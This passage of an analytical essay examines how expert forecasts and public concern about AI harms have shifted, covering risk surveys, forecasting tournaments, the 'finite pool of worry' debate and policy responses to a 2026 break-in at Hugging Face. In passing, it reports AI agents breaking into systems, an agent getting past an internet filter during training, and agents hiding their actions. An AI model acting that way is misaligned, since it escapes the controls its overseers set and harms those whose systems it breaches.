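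The World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings, surveyed about 1,500 specialists in business, government and academia during those same weeks. It asks them each year how severe global risks will be over two years and over ten. In the January 2024 report, the specialists ranked misinformation and disinformation first on the two-year list, although it had not been in the top ten a year earlier.

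| Report | Misinformation, two years | Misinformation, ten years | Adverse outcomes of AI, two years | Adverse outcomes of AI, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1st | 5th | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 1st | 5th | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 2nd | 4th | 30th | 5th |

The two-year forecast could soon be checked, because more than 60 countries held national elections in 2024. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. They found no evidence that any of them had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University studied 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, as when a candidate used a synthetic voice to speak to voters in another language. Most of the deceptive content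 would have been cheap to make without AI.

These studies count fakes that spread publicly, but they miss those sent in private messages and can't show how an election would have gone without fakes. The Forum's category also covers much more than deepfakes. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated campaign on TikTok, which had little to do with fabricated video. So the specialists may have been right about misinformation, while people who read the ranking as a forecast about AI were wrong.

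Experts hardly changed their minds afterwards. The Forum's respondents still ranked misinformation first in January 2025. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, weeks after the year's last big elections, were almost as concerned about AI-generated falsehoods as a year before. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 was more cautious, describing real uses of AI for manipulation as documented but not widespread. Someone who raised *p* after the Slovak recording ought to have lowered it after 2024, at least for the claim that fakes would soon decide elections. Fakes caused other harm, mostly through fraud and sexual images.

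In the Forum's other row, respondents have placed AI itself near the bottom of the two-year list and near the top of the ten-year list three times in a row. They evidently regard most AI harm as serious but not yet near-term. The next report, due in January 2027, should be the first to include answers given after the break-ins.

### When researchers expect human-level AI

The longest series of expert forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group in California. It asks everyone who recently published at leading AI conferences when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, meaning that machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey and compares it with earlier ones. AI Impacts published the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to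 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026, although the answers date from December 2024.

| Survey taken | Researchers | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of human extinction or similar loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The expected date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two. Forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry, changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both of those surveys, researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Their answers about whether machines would then rapidly improve themselves were also much the same as in 2016.

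The date also depends on wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task, the 2023 answer was 2116 and the 2024 answer was 2098. The two questions describe almost the same event, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap between the task and occupation forecasts. In 2023 researchers gave machines a 10% chance of doing all tasks by 2027, but of filling all occupations only by 2037. Someone with a 10% threshold and a five-year horizon would therefore have called human-level AI near-term if they used the question about tasks, but not if they used the one about occupations.

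Opinion on extinction changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean answer rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the latest survey. People like to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of them change their answer. A version of the question about people losing control of advanced AI already had a median of 10% in 2022.

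The question also covers more than extinction. Its wording is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and its main version has no time limit. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, went further than the question when he described the median as a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all". When AI Impacts asked some researchers in 2023 about the next 100 years, the median was 5%, which isn't enough by itself to class the harm as near-term on a five-year horizon.

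Forecasts of AI's ability and of its danger don't always move together. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier. Yet on a separate question, the share who gave it at least a 10% chance of extremely bad results fell from 48% to 38%.

AI Impacts also asks how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. These are the shares of respondents who answered "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

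| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |

In 2024, 46% were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents may call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. The table therefore doesn't show which harms researchers think are near-term. The ranking also depends on how the question is asked. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question.

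### Where forecasters underestimated progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, ran a forecasting tournament with questions it could later mark right or wrong. The participants were 80 experts on various global threats and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts had given this an average chance of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three standard tests of AI ability.

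For a second study, the institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause a major epidemic. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. But in a test the institute arranged with the company that had devised it, a model available in April 2025, before the study came out, already did about as well as the virologists.

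That is a good reason to revise *p*, though the size of the revision is debatable. A written test measures knowledge of laboratory problems, but making a virus also takes equipment and practical skill. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that one piece out of place makes the whole thing collapse.

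The institute now regularly surveys a standing panel of experts. Portfolio reports that the experts expected more progress than the public did in 71% of forecasts. For example, they thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. But the median expert still expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

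Underestimating what AI can do is different from underestimating the harm it will cause. The people who feared election deepfakes were right that the technology would become cheap and convincing, but they overestimated its effect. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while superforecasters put it at about 0.4%. The institute found no clear link between a person's accuracy on short-term questions and their view of such risks.

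In a later project it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and weeks of discussion hardly changed either figure. They then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Much of their disagreement was about the time horizon, since the groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years.

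### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, contains the most detailed expert judgement of AI harms over a short horizon. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries. They first answered in September 2025 and revised their answers in October and November, and 214 completed all three rounds.

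The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. The experts' judgements covered the five years to late 2030. Saeri and colleagues chose this period because it was short enough for experts to reason from visible trends and long enough to allow for sudden jumps in AI ability. They thought three years would tie the judgements too closely to current systems, and that ten or fifteen would add a lot of uncertainty without making the answers more useful.

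For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming business as usual, with no further safeguards, and once assuming that governments and companies take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

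Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. With the measures, all 24 were still at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%. Those five had the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
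| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) were the only other categories that stayed above 10%. AI that acts against human goals, the category closest to the Hugging Face attack, fell from about 17% to 9%.

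Saeri and colleagues warn against making too much of the 10% line. They call it "a descriptive reference level", and say that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it. Their results support this warning. All five risks that stayed above the line did so by one or two points, and the interval for false information under business as usual reaches below 10%. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, the smallest group for any risk. In a trial run, the researchers set the minimum financial loss for a catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after participants pointed out that some AI-related risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, and so would already have counted as catastrophes.

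The definition also covers very different events. A loss of $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, is far less severe than a million deaths. Two experts who both answered 20% may have been thinking of different events, one of a costly computer virus and the other of a nuclear war. The 2022 forecasting tournament used a much stricter definition, about 800 million deaths, and its estimates for AI by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

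The figures also can't be added together. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions that the categories overlap, so one disaster could count under several of them. The experts never estimated the chance of a catastrophe from AI as a whole, but NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that they saw "a 10 per cent chance that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm".

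The panel may also lean towards worry, because some members nominated themselves, all had worked on AI risk, and they rated only the risks they specialised in. Every member, however, chose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI came 8th of 24 for concern but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may stand out for reasons other than severity, which would be an example of the availability heuristic among experts.

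The last round ended eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. The study therefore can't show any effect of the break-ins, but a repeat with the same scale could.

### Experts after the break-ins

No large survey has yet asked experts the same question before and after July 2026. The answers in AI Impacts' fourth survey were more than 18 months old by September, though news reports that month could give the impression that it had made this comparison, because it came out amid the warnings from company staff.

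Smaller polls show a wide spread of opinion. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report. About 30% found it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. The poll has no earlier figures for comparison. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely human extinction or a comparable loss of control was before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors answered 60 to 80%, others thought the risk was low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

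Some individuals did say their views had moved. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He had already put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023, so he mainly changed his view of when it might happen. TVW reported in November that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, still thinks such fears are overblown and regards centralised control of AI as the biggest danger. Heidy Khlaaf told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and that forecasts of extinction give critics nothing to test.

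### Why expert judgements moved

Better evidence is the most natural explanation for the big change in 2023. Researchers had just seen language models do things that many had expected to take years, and the Forecasting Research Institute's results show that earlier forecasts had been too slow. Researchers were right to move the date closer, but it is less clear that they should have moved it by thirteen years. Forecasts for specific tasks moved by only one year, and being able to talk to a machine may have made general intelligence easier to imagine.

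Surveying a different panel can shift the median forecast without anybody changing their mind. In a survey of 2012 and 2013 by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. AI Impacts got 2061 three years later, but the difference may partly reflect who was surveyed. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) adds that the groups from such conferences gave the earliest dates.

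The best way to check whether expert judgement has moved is to ask the same people twice. A team did this in 2019 with some of the respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that their forecast moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small to rule out chance. Nobody has published a similar check for 2022 to 2023, when AI Impacts expanded its survey from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that the extra venues made no notable difference. The surveys may now miss some of the people who expect AI soonest, because researchers at the leading companies publish less than they used to and only 10% of all those invited in 2024 replied, down from 15%.

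Changes to the questions explain little of the shift in forecasts across AI Impacts' surveys. Almost all the questions stayed the same, according to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In 2023, half the researchers named a year for a given probability and the other half gave a probability for a given year. The first group's forecast for human-level AI was 17 years away and the second group's was 34, but even 34 years was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37.

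Wording matters far more when readers compare one survey with another. For example, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 team changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave answers almost a million times lower. The difference between the 3% from the 2022 tournament and the 10% from AI Impacts' latest survey is therefore mostly a result of asking different questions, and doesn't show that experts have tripled their estimate.

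Incentives are harder to measure. A company's staff may gain when people think its product is powerful, and a safety researcher's funding may depend on others taking the danger seriously. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. This may be because company researchers know more about unreleased systems, have a stake in the outcome, or joined because they already expected rapid progress. Researchers could narrow down these explanations by tracking the same people's forecasts as they change jobs.

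Incentives don't easily explain the change in AI Impacts' surveys, since most respondents had no product to promote and weren't named in the results. Incentives are an even weaker explanation for the 2022 tournament, whose forecasters knew the institute would score them for accuracy and still expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

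## Whether worry about one AI harm crowds out another

Since 2023, researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and fraud have complained that talk of extinction takes attention away from the harms they work on. Some people who fear extinction make the same complaint in reverse. Both sides assume that attention is limited and that people neglect one harm when another starts to look near-term. If they are right, every shift in judgement, even one justified by good evidence, leaves somebody worse off.

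### The distraction argument

In June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors said that talk of AI destroying humanity suits technology companies and hinders regulation of the harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

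A month earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) had written in a comment for the Oxford Internet Institute that a focus on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people AI is harming today. Britain's House of Lords took a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It thought fears of an AI apocalypse were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it would not rule out a catastrophe.

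The full argument has three premises:

- People and institutions can attend to only so much at once.
- Present and distant AI harms draw on the same limited supply, so more attention for one means less for the other.
- Lost attention means lost protection, because money, staff and laws follow attention.

Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that attention is scarce for societies as well as individuals, because people take cues from one another about what deserves notice and so tend to focus on the same thing. They feared that concern about AI would crowd out attention to climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

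*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges a more specific version of the crowding-out claim, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment and gives company leaders a larger role in the debate. It examines whether each supposed effect occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes attention from present harms. For instance, ChatGPT's popularity could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. These objections show that nobody has established the causal chain, but they don't show that it is false.

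Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, has made the opposite complaint, that smaller modern problems derailed the effort to prevent extinction. Others in his camp fear that money and talented staff will go to fixing whichever failure is visible this year. *Nature and the machines* criticises the *Nature* editors on different grounds, for failing to consider the consequences if they were wrong. That criticism is a good reply to anyone who wants to end the discussion of extinction, but it doesn't show whether the discussion takes away from other work.

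### Whether worry runs out

The idea that worry is limited goes back to a 1991 study by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, which found that people mostly preferred two bad events to happen on different days rather than the same day. Linville and Fischer proposed that coping with a loss uses up emotional resources, which take time to recover.

The psychologist Elke Weber developed the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people who become more worried about one danger become less worried about others. She and two colleagues tested it on farmers in Argentina, who rated several worries from 0 to 10 in two versions of a planning exercise. The second version added a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. The farmers worried more about the climate and less about politics in that version, although nothing about politics had changed.

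The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much larger test, because it gave nearly everyone a serious new worry at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Even after three months of lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose COVID-19.

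People did change what they talked about. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020. Extra tweets about the pandemic can't explain a fall of more than half just by raising the total number of tweets. Only about 1.5% of tweets contained "covid". Other tweets about the pandemic will have left the word out, but they would have had to outnumber all other tweets combined to cause such a fall.

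Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but did not worry less about climate change. The team's 2020 poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, describes about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When individuals became more worried about COVID-19, they tended to become more worried about climate change too. The researchers concluded that attention to threats may be finite, but that there is little evidence that worry is.

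Some studies do find that one worry crowds out another. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts, but calls the overall evidence mixed. Earlier studies also found that the 2008 recession displaced concern about the climate. Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 climate change had become a permanent worry for many British people, so a new worry could no longer displace it. Most AI harms are newer to the public than climate change was in 2020, so worry about them may be easier to displace.

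The poster also reports that when Twitter users and journalists gave more attention to COVID-19, they gave less to climate change and terrorism but more to unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic was affecting. A new danger seems to draw attention away from unrelated subjects and towards related ones. News about escaped AI agents might therefore take some attention away from climate change while bringing readers to other stories about AI.

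If a scare about future harms increases the total attention paid to AI, present harms can get more attention even as their share falls. Suppose present harms get 80% of the attention, and a scare then doubles the total while cutting their share to 60%. The attention they get rises from 0.8 to 1.2 times the original total. With a 60% share, they would get less attention than before only if the total had grown by less than a third.

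Some writers go further and deny that the two kinds of harm compete. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, say the scarcity is only apparent, because work on building safe machines would help with many of the problems that critics want to put first. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make existential risks worse, which is close to Kasirzadeh's argument about accumulating damage. Both points hold for measures such as independent audits, which could catch a biased hiring program or a dangerous agent. They don't help a foundation with one million dollars choose between two good applications, one to test hiring software and one to study how agents hide their actions.

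### What happens when people read about extinction

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

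Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix likelihood with severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it occurred. The June experiment used all three questions. The likelihood answers are estimates of *p*(*T*), like those in Zhang and Dafoe's survey.

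These are the effects of reading about extinction, compared with reading nothing.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in average rating | Adjusted *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
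| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *P* value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the *P* values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% cutoff about three of those would look true by chance even if all were false.

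Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly misses the cutoff after adjustment. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June coefficient and its unadjusted *P* value of 0.45 imply a 95% interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which is consistent with a small fall but not with one of 0.42. The experiments differed in that half the May participants were British and each person in May rated only one statement of each kind. Still, the June result is evidence against the claim that a few headlines about extinction make people noticeably less concerned about bias.

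Participants sensibly thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is a little strange, because few people can really think that biased software would matter as much as the end of humanity. They may have marked anything serious as an eight or a nine, which would leave little room on the scale to show a difference. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are much more worried about present risks, a conclusion that comes from the ratings of likelihood and capability.

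A bigger limitation is that participants did not have to choose between harms. Someone who has just read about extinction can rate every danger as serious, but a minister with time for only one of two bills has to prioritise. The experiments also measured answers given straight after reading five short texts, and several years of headlines might have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

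The experiments could also test Yudkowsky's complaint, because one group read only about present harms. But the article reports only how the existential headlines affected readers, and the effect may not be the same in the other direction.

### Concern without priority

People can worry about AI without making it a priority. In the survey of 3,008 registered voters that Jain described, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Of all the voters surveyed, 25% thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two.

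By these figures, about 2% of voters thought extinction likely and also made AI a top issue, while about 4% made it a top issue without thinking extinction likely. So roughly 7% of voters who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes both percentages imprecise, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether people treated it as a political priority.

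This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the question about extinction set no time limit, and a voter may think that politicians can do more about rents than about superintelligence. Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see it affect their lives. He compares it with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would damage Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling.

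In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say that campaigners' messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and concluded that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, talk of extinction probably generates too little political energy to draw much away from present harms.

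*Credible Threat* found that people who saw the coronavirus or climate change as a greater threat were more willing to support public spending on research to reduce it, even after controlling for political views. But supporting a programme in a survey is easier than giving up something else for it.

The break-ins of July 2026 did not push AI near the top of voters' list of issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found in October that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, which placed AI eleventh of 16 issues. The 44% isn't comparable with the earlier 6%, because voters could call any number of issues very important. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reported a similar ordering, in which about four in ten voters wanted Congress to give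 high priority to AI laws and about eight in ten wanted the same for living costs. AI was already climbing before the summer. In a poll that Gizmodo covered in April, it ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other.

The AI issue that voters felt most directly was the building of data centres near them. Pew found that 61% disliked political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and 8% liked them. In *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026), 42% called limits on such building very important or the most important issue. If a new worry about AI was competing with discrimination for voters' attention that autumn, it may have been data centres as much as extinction.

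### What happened to money and laws after 2023

Officials, foundations and companies can protect people from a harm that the public ranks 29th, so the distraction argument could hold for institutions even if it is wrong about the public. The wave of concern about extinction in spring 2023 is a first chance to check this.

The Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million that August, its largest grant to the group up to then. It also gave $1.1 million to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of current systems. On 1 November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days earlier, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as tests of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January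 2025, ending both kinds of protection.

Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the most prominent meeting on AI that year, fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt mainly with catastrophic ones. The organisers replied that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. They may have been right, but campaigners against bias still had only one of the four sessions.

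Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who studied election deepfakes, once accepted the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year before. The behaviour of institutions had persuaded him, because he thought campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had repeatedly benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, even though they were mostly unwilling to cooperate.

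None of this shows what would have happened without the scare. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of the money may already have been on its way before the scare, and the groups might have received more without it.

### Focusing events and the response of 2026

Political scientists have studied how sudden events change what governments work on. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued over oil-spill legislation for more than a decade before the spill, and it passed a law the year after.

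Birkland found that dramatic events matter most when organised groups have proposals ready. Environmental groups could use an oil spill this way, whereas hurricanes had no comparable lobby and changed the agenda less. This agrees with Alexander's view that such events mainly help already-worried people to coordinate. It also suggests that an incident will draw attention to whichever AI harm has the best-prepared advocates, which may not be the harm the incident is evidence for.

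Anthony Downs's 1972 essay on the "issue-attention cycle" describes how public attention to a problem tends to rise and fall. Experts know about the problem before the public does. Then an event causes alarm, along with confidence that the problem can be fixed. People gradually learn what a solution would cost, lose interest, and turn to a newer problem. But Downs thought that agencies and programmes created during the alarm often outlive it, so a problem that has been through the cycle usually gets more attention afterwards than before.

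The attack on Hugging Face fits Birkland's definition fairly well, and the companies were the first to respond. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. The attack was not its only reason, because it was also deciding at the time whether its next model had reached a critical level of hacking ability. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

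On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Later that month OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models after an agent got past an internet filter during training, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

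Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, and on 5 October the New York City Council heard evidence on AI risks from company staff and people who had recently left. Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating several AI companies. According to Axios, that investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack does not appear to have prompted it.

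A single visible measure against an AI harm might crowd out further measures against the *same* harm. Weber, who proposed the finite pool of worry, has also described a "single action bias", in which people who take one step against a danger feel relieved and take no more. Argentine farmers who could store grain, for example, were less likely to have crop insurance, though they may have needed it less. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An official who has just signed such an accord could feel the same relief.

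### Which harms gained and which lost

Most of this effort went into containing agents and limiting their hacking ability. At the companies, the pauses took time from training and releasing models rather than from work on discrimination. The accord's auditors could in principle examine any harm, but what they examine will depend largely on what the companies ask them to look for.

The clearest setback that summer for efforts against a present harm came from Europe. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026) reported that a law in force since 27 July postpones the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems, including hiring software, to December 2027 and August 2028. Although the law took effect six days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, the attack cannot have caused the delay. The European Commission had proposed it in November 2025, mainly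 to make compliance easier for businesses. The same law bans AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent, which strengthens protection against another present harm.

Advocates for action on present harms were also still heard during the most anxious weeks. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI law and a single regulator. The government's update on its AI plans, published a week earlier, had listed no bill on the most advanced models, and neither camp had gained a law in Britain at the other's expense.

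A before-and-after comparison of staffing would miss posts that a team would have gained if the attack had not happened. Suppose a regulator has 20 people working on discrimination and five on dangerous agents, and after the attack it hires ten more for agents. The discrimination team still has 20 people, but if the regulator would otherwise have hired five people and put four of them on discrimination, the team is four people smaller than it would have been. To detect this, researchers would need to compare staffing and enforcement records from several regulators, including some whose governments hardly reacted to the attack. No such comparison appears to exist for 2026, and spending figures for the year will mostly reflect budgets that governments set before July.

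## Setting the threshold by horizon, likelihood and severity

A regulator dividing its staff between discrimination and dangerous AI agents has to decide which harms to address first. Without a written rule, it will tend to prioritize whatever harm the latest incident involved. The most common alternative is to set a horizon in years, estimate how likely each harm is within that horizon and how much damage it would do, and apply a rule chosen in advance. An incident can still change the priorities, but only if someone revises an estimate and defends the revision.

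### The UK National Risk Register

The British government does this for floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. It keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and publishes an external version, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). That edition covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

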